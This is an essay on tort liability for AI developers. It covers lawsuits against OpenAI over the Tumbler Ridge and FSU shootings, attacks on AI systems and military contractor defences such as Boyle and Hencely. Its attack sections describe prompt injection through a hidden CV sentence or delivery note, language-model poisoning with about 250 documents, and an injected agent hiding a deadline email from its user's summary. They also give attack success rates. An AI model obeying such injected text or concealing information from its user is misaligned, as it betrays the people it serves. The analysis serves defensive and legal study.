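The Taskforce also gave weight to how general-purpose a system is. The maker of a tool for reading medical scans knows who will use it and which mistakes would hurt patients, while the developer of a foundation model cannot list all its uses. A claimant would therefore find it harder to show that a particular use of a foundation model was foreseeable. This is a sensible reason for leniency when a customer uses the model in an unusual but honest way. It is less persuasive for crime, because a model that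 can help with more tasks can also help with more kinds of crime, and a developer can test for the worst of them.

A&O Shearman doubts the knife comparison for a related reason, which is that misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. It adds that English courts have been willing to hear ambitious claims. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal let a claim proceed against a shipbroker that had sold a ship for scrap, knowing the ship would probably go to dangerous breaking yards in Bangladesh. But English judges are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an indefinite group of people, and a chatbot's user could attack almost anyone.

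The Taskforce was much more willing to hold developers liable when an AI system acts autonomously. Freshfields explains that autonomous acts resemble human decisions, which can break the chain of causation, but that treating them the same way might leave nobody responsible. According to A&O Shearman, however, the Taskforce acknowledged that courts may find it difficult to impose liability on AI providers for the most autonomous systems without developing the law.

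Some crimes will involve both misuse by a person and an autonomous act by the AI. Suppose a fraudster tells an AI agent to get money out of a company, and the agent decides on its own to break into the payroll system. The developer would probably not be liable for misuse, but here the agent chose the method. A court could ask whether the developer should have expected its agent to respond to such an instruction in this way, which would at least direct attention to the developer's testing.

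### The suits over two shootings

In February 2026 an attacker carried out a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia. On 2 September, teachers, students and a principal who were present sued OpenAI in a federal court in California. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports their central allegation, that OpenAI knew from ChatGPT messages that the suspect was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) adds that they claim the company could have prevented the shooting. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that the 30 new plaintiffs brought the number of claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, to 37.

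British Columbia itself sued OpenAI later that month over its failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province alleges that staff flagged the messages as dangerous and recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders refused (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI said after the shooting that it had banned the account in June 2025, but that the messages had not met its threshold for referral to the police.

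British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in mid-September (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Its lawyers say any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). A judge could accept that argument without deciding whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

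The choice of court matters because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, whereas American juries can award much more. Canadian law can also make it hard to hold a defendant liable for a third party's acts. In 2018 Canada's Supreme Court rejected a claim against a garage that had left a car unlocked with its keys inside. Two teenagers stole the car and crashed it, and one of them suffered a severe brain injury. The court thought the garage could have foreseen a theft, but found that the evidence did not show it should have foreseen an injury. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would answer that OpenAI had much more specific evidence of danger than the garage did.

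The Florida State University suits, over the 2025 campus shooting there, depend more on what ChatGPT told the gunman. OpenAI argues that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information. This resembles the fertiliser makers' defence, since facts are also harmless in most people's hands. It is a good defence if ChatGPT only supplied facts available to anyone on a campus website or in a gun manual. If the gunman could have found the same facts with a quick search, the answers may not even have been a cause of the shooting. The defence would be much weaker if the conversation had made his purpose plain, just as a shopkeeper can't sell a kitchen knife to someone who has just said whom he wants to stab.

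### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

OpenAI could argue in defence to the Tumbler Ridge claims that it had no duty to warn anybody. American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, even if a phone call would prevent it. The main exception is for defendants who have a special relationship with the attacker or the victim.

The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a psychologist at the university that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

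The plaintiffs could argue that people confide in ChatGPT much as they confide in a therapist. But a therapist has clinical training and agrees to treat a particular patient, whereas OpenAI offers an account to almost anyone. Another obstacle is *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A boy in custody had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released. The county let him go home without warning anyone, and he killed a child. The same court found no duty to warn the parents or the local police, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. If the Tumbler Ridge messages never identified the school or anyone in it, OpenAI could rely on *Thompson*.

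### Once the developer has flagged a user

Every large chatbot company knows that some of its users will be violent, but its knowledge becomes much more specific once its staff have read one user's messages and concluded that he is dangerous. The company can no longer easily say that the crime was unforeseeable, which was Hoeveler's concern. It also has some power to prevent the harm, as the Taskforce's exception requires. Its model's millions of other uses become largely irrelevant, because the decision concerns a single account.

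An automated alert about a chatbot user is by itself a poor reason to call the police, but a human reviewer's recommendation could be a good one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. The company's software flags 9 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 people. Only about one in 1,100 flagged users is planning an attack. If human reviewers dismiss all but 100 of the false alarms and keep 8 of the real ones, about one in 13 of the remaining users is planning an attack.

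Even a reliable flag does not automatically create a legal duty. In American courts, a party that undertakes to protect others is usually liable for doing so carelessly only if the carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on the protection. The school in Tumbler Ridge can hardly have relied on monitoring it did not know about. The plaintiffs would have a better argument if they could show that ChatGPT had encouraged the attacker, because a party that helps create a danger is more likely to have a duty to address it.

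They also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. The Third Circuit doubted that a general warning to fertiliser dealers would have stopped the bombers. A report naming one person would have been far more useful to the police, who could have visited her and checked whether she had access to guns. But they might have found no grounds to act, and OpenAI can argue that nobody knows what the police would have done.

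A duty based on what a company knows could also discourage it from monitoring. A&O Shearman noticed a similar problem in the Taskforce's suggestion that developers who send out safety updates may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. The firm thought developers would still have good reason to send them, since failing to do so could be careless. Courts could similarly ask what a reasonable developer would have found out through monitoring, so that a developer would gain nothing by avoiding warnings.

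A duty to report every disturbing message would send police to the homes of novelists and unhappy teenagers, and people in distress might stop talking about how they feel. A more reasonable rule would require a report only when trained reviewers think a threat is credible and serious. If British Columbia's account is accurate, OpenAI's own staff had reached a similar judgement. Its leaders may have had good reasons to overrule them, perhaps that the messages were vague or months old, but they should have to explain those reasons whether or not the law required them to call the police.

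## Attacks that make an AI system fail

In the attack case, false positioning signals make the drone malfunction, whereas someone who uses a chatbot to plan a shooting is misusing a product that works. The delivery company and its operator are victims along with the pedestrian. The case is closer to hijackers forcing Boeing's cockpit doors than to bombers buying fertiliser, because the attacker exploits a weakness that the product had when the developer sold it. The developer can still argue that a deliberate attack is a superseding cause, but that argument is less convincing if the weakness was well known.

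Some attacks involve both system failure and misuse. For example, a user who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules makes the safeguards fail so that he can misuse the rest of the system.

### Four kinds of attack

The oldest of these attacks on machine learning uses *altered inputs*. An image classifier scores each possible label and picks the highest. Small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can give a wrong label the highest score, even if a person would notice nothing odd. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) mentions stickers that make a vision system misread a stop sign, and altered cheques that a bank's software reads as worth more.

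*Prompt injection* works on AI agents that read text written by outsiders. A job applicant might hide a sentence in her CV telling the screening system to approve her. Suppose the delivery company uses an agent that reads customers' delivery notes and plans the drones' routes. A malicious customer could hide an instruction in a note, and the agent might follow it as if it came from the company.

An attacker can also *corrupt the training data*, so that the model learns something wrong before anyone buys it. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which corrupted health data changed the doses for a tenth of patients by 359%.

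*Jamming* drowns out the radio signals that a drone needs for steering or positioning. Like spoofing, it does not have to fool the AI's reasoning. But the developer decides what the drone does when a signal disappears or stops making sense.

### How far defences have come

Defences against altered images have improved slowly. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy on a standard collection of small pictures when an attacker could slightly change every pixel, about three points above the previous record. Good classifiers get well over 95% of the same pictures right when they are unaltered.

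Poisoning a language model is easier than many people had assumed. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting about 250 documents in a model's training data could make it produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The number hardly changed with the size of the model, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Their largest experiments tested only this fairly harmless effect. A real attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data.

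The most detailed figures concern prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in late 2025, a single strong attack succeeded against Anthropic's model 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Attacks succeeded much more often against some rival models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Every model failed, from 0.5% of attempts for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly steady rate. However, they had advantages that real attackers usually lack, such as seeing the agent's whole conversation before writing the attack.

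By July 2026 the results were much better. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 against attackers who refined their methods, and gave these success rates for the version that reasons at length before acting:

| Setting | Tries per scenario | Previous model, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards | Scenarios broken despite safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
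| Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard | 200 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The browsing result is impressive, but some attacks might still succeed. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, attackers might be able to break up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios within ten tries, based on a common statistical rule that sets the upper limit at about three divided by the number of trials. Attackers might also get more than ten tries.

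Later models have continued this progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on the company's own test of resistance to instructions hidden in outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses before release, partly because the usual tests had become too easy for its latest models.

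However, more testing does not always make a model safer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on attacks that had worked against it. One attack tool had produced 7,132 successful attacks and another 4,282. New attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller one. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, since a tool that finds a trick tends to reword it thousands of times. A developer that says it trained its agent on thousands of attacks may therefore have covered only a few different tricks.

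Products already on the market are also vulnerable. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are building tools for the same purpose.

### If attackers can fool every model

Siva Kumar and colleagues ask whether a consumer drone's maker is negligent if somebody fools the drone's image recognition and the drone causes damage, even though the maker used the best recognition system available. The question is hard because other researchers had argued that attackers can find a way to fool any model that makes some errors in testing, and every realistic model does.

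In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues did not think the law settled the question. There was no industry standard for protecting a model against such attacks, and courts had generally not held software vendors liable for attacks on ordinary software. The drone's maker might also have taken its model from a university, converted it to different software and run it on another company's servers, which would make it hard to establish which part had failed.

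Using the best model is a good answer to a claim that the drone maker should have used a better one, but not to a claim about the rest of the drone. In 1928, two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but a federal appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Similarly, a drone maker that knows attackers can fool any camera might be careless if it relies on a camera alone, even if all its rivals do the same.

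This question has also become easier to answer since 2018, because developers now publish measurements of how often attacks succeed. On one benchmark, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against the related Luna model. Every model can still be fooled, but the choice of model now matters. Dziemian and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack, and thought the way a developer trains its models matters more.

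Courts also have more benchmarks for judging a developer's conduct. ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI systems, and legislators have started to impose security duties. These don't yet amount to a settled standard of care, and the best available model can change within months. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can switch models fairly easily, but one whose vision software is already in thousands of drones has to test and install a replacement. A court should probably give the second company more time.

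### A weakness that nobody can fully remove

Some weaknesses are well known but have no complete fix. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that prompt injection is probably such a weakness.

SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the website's database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands separate from the visitor's text, so the database never runs that text. A language model has no such barrier, because it receives the developer's instructions and the outsider's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Training can make it more likely to follow the developer's instructions, but cannot guarantee that it will. David C concludes that prompt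 injection may never be "totally mitigated" and that developers should aim to make attacks less likely and less harmful. OpenAI acknowledged something similar that month, The Decoder reports. The better results of 2026 are compatible with this view, because they show only that attacks fail more often.

A developer who has read such a statement can't call prompt injection unforeseeable. The development-risk defence would probably fail too if a court followed the English ruling on infected blood, because the danger is known. But an agent should be considered negligently designed because of how its developer deals with this weakness, not merely because the weakness exists. The agent that reads delivery notes illustrates the developer's choices.

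One defence is to restrict what the agent can do. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. The agent could then change the customer's own drop-off point but not another customer's route, and ordinary code could enforce the minimum height and the no-fly map whatever the agent requested. These restrictions would barely affect the delivery company's service, but they would make a personal assistant that people buy to read their email and act on it much less useful. The Record reports that the person who proposed one such solution conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

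**The developer can limit what the agent is sold for.** David C writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs". The developer could sell the agent for scheduling deliveries but forbid its use to steer drones over crowds. This is practical for a specialised product. The developer of a general-purpose model can put similar limits in its contracts, but it may not know what its customers have connected the model to.

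A warning is useful to the delivery company, which decides what the agent can control, but much less useful to anyone watching the agent work. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, contestants generally had to hide the attack from the user as well as carry it out. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about an important deadline as read and left it out of its summary, which would have looked normal to the user.

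Attackers often need several tries, so monitoring can reveal them through their failed attempts. David C recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and use of tools, and investigating failed requests. Siva Kumar and colleagues also wanted systems designed to support investigations, because good records can help identify and eventually prosecute an attacker. The same records could help an injured person prove what happened. But monitoring can't stop an attack that works the first time, and somebody has to act on the alerts. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the right test run but let the run continue.

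Some risk will remain after all this. Selling the agent may still be reasonable if it does much more good than harm, just as selling cars is. But the pedestrian has not agreed to take that risk, so even if the sale was reasonable, it remains an open question whether she should bear the loss.

Restricting an agent's powers should usually come first, because it limits the damage even if nobody notices the attack. A developer that gives an agent broad powers and relies on a warning or a filter is harder to defend, especially if it advertised the filter as a complete solution. David C advises buyers to beware of anyone who claims they can "stop" prompt injection.

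### Why attackers change the cost-benefit calculation

The calculation for the second sensor compared its cost, *X*, with the harm it would avoid, (*p* − *q*) × *H*. That works for glare because adding a sensor has no effect on the sunlight. In an attack, *p* and *q* depend partly on how the attackers change their methods in response.

VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, the attack had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An attacker who can choose will pick the graphical interface, so an average across the two settings would understate the risk to the victim.

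A simple model is that an attacker compares his options and picks the one with the highest expected gain:

*s* × *V* − *c*,

where *s* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the prize to him and *c* is the cost of trying. If no option has a positive gain, he leaves the drone alone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that stealing a drone's cargo is worth $10,000. Sending the drone false positioning signals costs $1,000 per attempt and works 50% of the time. Hiding an instruction in a delivery note costs $500 and works 30% of the time. Better defences would cut these success rates to 5% and 3%.

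| Situation | Gain from false signals | Gain from hidden instruction | Attacker's choice | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | $4,000 | $2,500 | False signals | 50% |
| Defence against false signals only | −$500 | $2,500 | Hidden instruction | 30% |
| Defence against hidden instructions only | $4,000 | −$200 | False signals | 50% |
| Both defences | −$500 | −$200 | No attack | 0% |
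| Both defences, cargo worth $50,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 | False signals | 5% |

If each successful attack causes $100,000 of harm, the ordinary calculation values the defence against false signals at $45,000 per would-be attacker, because it cuts that method's success rate by 45 percentage points. Its actual value is only $20,000, because the attacker switches to hiding instructions in the delivery note. The defence against hidden instructions is worth nothing by itself. Together, the two defences are worth $50,000, because the attacker gives up. A court that considered each precaution separately could therefore excuse a developer for omitting the defence against hidden instructions, even though the two together were well worth buying.

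The last row shows that a design can become inadequate even if the drone stays the same. If the delivery company starts carrying expensive medicines, its existing defences may no longer deter thieves. A developer that approves the new cargo should redo the calculation.

An attack method that works once can also work elsewhere. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 almost identical attacks that between them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. If every drone runs the same software, *H* should include the harm that an attacker could do by reusing a method before the developer fixes the software.

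Attackers in this model are more calculating than many real ones, some of whom act out of spite or curiosity. Developers can also only guess at *V* and *c*. A thief who gives up on one company's drones may rob a rival's instead, in which case the public gains less than the developer does. Even so, a rough estimate that allows for attackers switching methods when one stops working is better than a precise one that assumes they won't.

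### Jammed drones in Ukraine

In war, attackers have so much to gain that defences rarely deter them. Skydio, a Californian company, sent hundreds of its drones to Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Russian electronic warfare had sent the drones off course and that they were lost. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, conceded that the drone model had not been very successful at the front.

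The Russians directly caused those losses. But an army buys reconnaissance drones to use against an enemy, so the drones have to withstand enemy interference. The risk of jamming was also known, since international monitors in eastern Ukraine had been reporting interference with their own drones since 2014. It would have been a fault to leave such jamming out of the test programme, whatever the Russians did later.

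The testers are harder to blame for failing to predict exactly how the jamming would change. The defence analyst Daniel Patt told Congress that the Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, and 6% six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted. A drone could pass a properly run test and be nearly useless two months later. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues warn in *Software-Defined Defence* (2026) that conditions in the field can undermine safety arguments that rest on testing alone. They want developers to keep testing and updating military software after delivery, and they list adversarial testing and trials of jamming-resistant communications among the tasks for 2026 and 2027.

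Better designs turned out to be possible. Skydio's next model could navigate without satellite signals, and both sides in Ukraine now fly some drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cables can snag, however, and they limit a drone's range. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. These improvements don't prove that the first design was careless, and American courts generally do not let claimants use a later fix to prove an earlier fault. The fairest criticism of a maker in Skydio's position would concern what it knew about jamming before it shipped the drones and how quickly it acted once the first ones went missing.

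## Systems built to a military customer's orders

In American courts, developers of military equipment have seldom had to pay when their designs contributed to an accident. Under *Feres v. United States*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision, members of the armed forces generally cannot sue the government for injuries in service, so an injured soldier often has only the contractor to sue. The contractor can argue in its defense that it built what the military ordered. This defense can protect a company whose design was plainly at fault, whether or not an operator, an enemy or the weather caused the accident.

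### The helicopter hatch

On 27 April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out and drowned. His father sued Sikorsky, the division of United Technologies that made the helicopter. The escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure would hold it shut once the helicopter was submerged, and other equipment obstructed the handle. The father also alleged that Sikorsky had repaired the flight controls badly. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. It found no adequate proof that Sikorsky, rather than the Navy, had done the faulty repair, and it held that the company was not liable for the hatch because the military had approved the design.

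The rule for such cases comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). Injury claims normally arise under state law, but federal law can displace (preempt) state law where the two conflict. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, found that such a conflict was possible here because the government's contract required Sikorsky to build the specified hatch, while Virginia law, as the father understood it, required a different one.

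Scalia also relied on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for its employees' carelessness but makes an exception for officials' "discretionary" decisions. He thought choosing a helicopter's design was such a decision, because it can involve trading some safety for effectiveness in combat. If contractors had to pay for such choices, they would raise their prices, and the government would bear a cost that Congress had protected it from.

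A contractor therefore escapes liability for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

- The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the United States about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The first two conditions are meant to ensure that an official considered the feature in question. Without the third, a supplier would have a reason to keep quiet about a danger, since it might lose the contract by disclosing it.

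Scalia gave two examples where state law would still apply. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way their hatches open. If a contract for an air conditioner specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can meet the contract and also add a safety feature that state law requires.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought the government's approval might be only a "rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. The defence would then protect a choice that nobody in government had made. It would also apply against anyone the product injured, including children on the beach if the helicopter had crashed there. Brennan added that contractors had long lobbied Congress for such a defence without success.

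Lower courts have partly answered his first objection. In 1989 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, denied General Dynamics the defence after five Navy divers died in a submarine's diving chamber. Navy officials had signed the drawings, but the judges wanted evidence that they had actually evaluated the design. Still, the defence often works. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* describes a 2019 ruling about an Osprey aircraft whose engine failed after taking in sand during a landing. The defence barred the claims against the manufacturers.

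### The families of Flight 655

The families of four passengers on Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, had even less success. They sued the government and 12 contractors in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (*Nejad v. United States*, 1989). The judge ruled that the case raised a "political question", meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. He thought courts had no standards for judging how much care a warship should take in combat.

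The Ninth Circuit judges in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) disagreed with him about that. They reasoned that the Supreme Court had reviewed the Navy's seizure of two fishing boats during the Spanish-American War, and that a claim for money would not require judges to direct military operations. But the families in *Koohi* also lost, for other reasons.

Their claim against the government failed because the Federal Tort Claims Act has a second exception, for the "combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war. The judges applied it even though Congress had not declared war on Iran. They thought Congress did not want sailors to worry about lawsuits while making life-or-death decisions. They also saw little sense in compensating the victims of carelessness when the two sides in a war deliberately harm so many other innocent people.

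The companies that built the ship's Aegis system had no such immunity. But the judges reasoned from *Boyle* that the combatant-activities exception could also preempt claims against contractors. They said that nobody in combat owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force, so neither the Navy nor its suppliers owed that duty to the passengers.

The Ninth Circuit went much further than *Boyle*. It never asked whether the Navy had chosen the Aegis displays or whether the contractors had disclosed what they knew about them, so its reasoning would also have protected a company that had hidden a serious flaw. The judges stressed that the airliner had left an airport shared with the military, was flying near a combat zone and had failed to communicate its civilian status to the crew. But the airliner had been transmitting a civilian code, and a better identification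 system might have helped the crew recognise it.

The United States later paid compensation without admitting fault, including $61.8 million for the Iranian victims under a 1996 settlement with Iran. Because the government paid, the compensation did not establish whether Aegis was badly designed.

### The bomber at Bagram

Other appeals courts extended this protection from weapons to services. The Fourth Circuit held that in wartime, federal law preempted claims against any contractor integrated into combat activities under military command, even one that had disobeyed its instructions. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in 2026, in a case about a suicide bombing.

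Ahmad Nayeb, a former Taliban insurgent, worked for a subcontractor of the Fluor Corporation in the vehicle yard at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. On 12 November 2016 he was walking towards a crowd gathering for a Veterans Day run when Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, tried to question him. Nayeb detonated a suicide vest, killing himself and five others and wounding 17. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries and is permanently disabled. The Army thought that by stepping in, he had probably prevented a far worse attack.

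Nayeb had spent about four months building the vest at work, according to Army Times' *Lax security allowed suicide bomber to kill 5 on Bagram Airfield* (2017). He borrowed tools that his job did not require, including a device for measuring voltage and current, which he checked out nine times. Fluor was supposed to keep him in constant view when he was outside his work site. Instead it relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee, and on the day of the attack Nayeb went undetected for nearly an hour. The Army's inquiry concluded that Fluor's complacency and lack of reasonable supervision were "the primary contributing factor".

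The inquiry also faulted the base. Nobody had told its counterintelligence office that a former insurgent worked in the vehicle yard, and its security forces were understaffed. The Army had vetted Nayeb, learned of his Taliban past and approved him. So Fluor could point to the carelessness of its customer, as well as to the murderer himself, as outside causes.

Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law for negligently supervising Nayeb, letting him have the tools, and keeping him on. The lower courts dismissed the suit under the Fourth Circuit's rule. The U.S. Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on 22 April 2026.

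Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, found nothing in the Constitution or any statute that expressly barred the claims. He read *Boyle* as protecting a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the lawsuit challenges. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but not to leave Nayeb unsupervised or lend him the tools he used to make a bomb, and Army rules required the opposite. Fluor could have obeyed both the Army and South Carolina law, like the air conditioner manufacturer in Scalia's example.

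Thomas left open some wartime defences. Federal interests might still preempt a claim if the challenged action "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision" and state law would conflict with it. He took these words from a case described in Jenner & Block's *SCOTUS Denies Cert in Case About Preemption*. A cargo plane had crashed, killing all eight people on board, and the relatives of six of them sued the air traffic controller's employer.

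### The dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued that the Constitution gives only the federal government the power to wage war, so state law cannot interfere with that power. The Army had accepted the risk of employing a man like Nayeb under its "Afghan First" policy, which was meant to build up the local economy and draw former Taliban members away from the insurgency.

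Alito's best point is about what would happen at a trial. Fluor had said it would blame the military, which is immune from the suit and so would not be a defendant. Fluor's lawyers could question commanders about why they had let Nayeb on to the base, and ask for secret documents. A South Carolina jury might then have to decide whether a wartime policy was sensible. The court might even have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016, and the Afghan civil code covers causation in a single sentence. Under South Carolina law, Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the Army was partly at fault.

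These are real drawbacks, and they would arise in many suits over military AI, since a developer will naturally defend itself by blaming the people who used its system. But the Fourth Circuit had itself concluded that a court could resolve Hencely's claims without judging whether the military's decisions were reasonable. Its rule would also have protected a contractor that ignored the military's orders, and it is hard to see how that would help the military. Thomas also noted that the Defense Department had warned contractors in 2008 not to expect the government's immunity to shield them from accountability for their own actions.

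### Questions the ruling leaves open

The U.S. Supreme Court's formal judgment in *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation* (2026), issued after its decision, sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit for further proceedings. The decision did not establish that Fluor was liable. The majority only assumed that the company had acted against instructions, so Fluor can still dispute the Army's account.

*Hencely* also concerned services, whereas *Boyle* concerned equipment, and *Boyle*'s three-part test for equipment still stands. AI contracts often cover both. A company may deliver a model and then send engineers to connect it to the army's databases, adjust it and keep it running. A claim that one of those engineers ignored a security rule would resemble Hencely's, while a claim that the model was badly designed would be closer to Boyle's.

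Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability*, written by lawyers who advise contractors, calls the new standard vague and unworkable because the military asks contractors for all kinds of help but does not always tell them how to provide it. The firm recommends that contractors collect evidence that the government approved their methods. That could encourage useful discussions of risk before anyone gets hurt, but contractors might also collect signatures without discussing the risks.

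Contractors have other defences that *Hencely* did not address. One is the political question doctrine, although *9th Circuit Finds Dismissal Of Claims Was Error, But Jurisdiction Not Met* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit declined to apply it to former service members' claims over an anti-malarial drug. Another is the state secrets privilege, which can end a case that depends on classified evidence. In 1991 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the family of a sailor who died when Iraqi missiles hit the USS Stark, because the family could not prove without military secrets that the ship's defensive weapons were defective. A targeting model's error rates could easily be secret too.

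Even so, Freshfields' *Supreme Court Narrows “Battlefield Preemption” for Government Contractors* (2026) predicts that more cases will reach discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Developers might then have to explain their designs even in cases they eventually win. Contractors may also charge more to cover this risk. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that they are ready to reconsider their pricing. Congress could settle much of this by statute, as it did for contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme.

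Weapons makers' liability depends heavily on whether *Koohi* is still good law. Neither opinion in *Hencely* cites it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) names the D.C. and Third Circuits as courts whose tests no longer stand, but does not mention *Koohi*. *Koohi* therefore still binds judges in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, unless they find that it clearly cannot be reconciled with *Hencely*.

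The two are arguably compatible. The Navy itself decided to fire on the airliner, and the victims were people it had directed force against, whereas Hencely was an American soldier on his own base. But the families in *Koohi* also challenged the design of Aegis, and that design was the Navy's decision only if the Navy had chosen the features they complained about. Thomas's reasoning seems to require courts to examine the particular conduct a lawsuit challenges. If so, weapons makers would have to meet the three conditions in *Boyle*, like other suppliers of military equipment.

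The difference would matter after a strike like the one on the school in Minab. If a pupil's parents sued a company whose software had helped select the target, the company could cite *Koohi* and argue it owed no duty of care to anyone in a building the military had chosen to attack. If *Koohi* no longer protects suppliers in this way, the company would have to show what the military had approved and what the company had disclosed.

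### Three ways an army might buy AI

To see how *Boyle* applies to AI, suppose the US Army uses the delivery drones to carry supplies around a base in Arizona. Low sun blinds a drone's camera, and the drone hits a cable and falls on a soldier. Nobody is fighting, so *Koohi* is irrelevant, and the soldier sues the developer.

If the Army ordered standard drones from a catalogue, with the same vision model that delivery companies get, the developer would be very unlikely to succeed with the contractor defence, because the drones are like the stock helicopters in Scalia's example. Testing a few drones before buying would not help the developer much, since the Army would have accepted the product without choosing how its camera deals with glare. The defence might work if the Army had asked for an alteration. For example, the civilian drones might be programmed not to fly towards low sun, and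 the Army might have had that rule removed so that supplies could arrive at dusk. The developer could then defend the removal as the Army's choice, provided it had explained the danger. The same reasoning would apply to a commercial language model if the military had asked the developer to loosen its safeguards.

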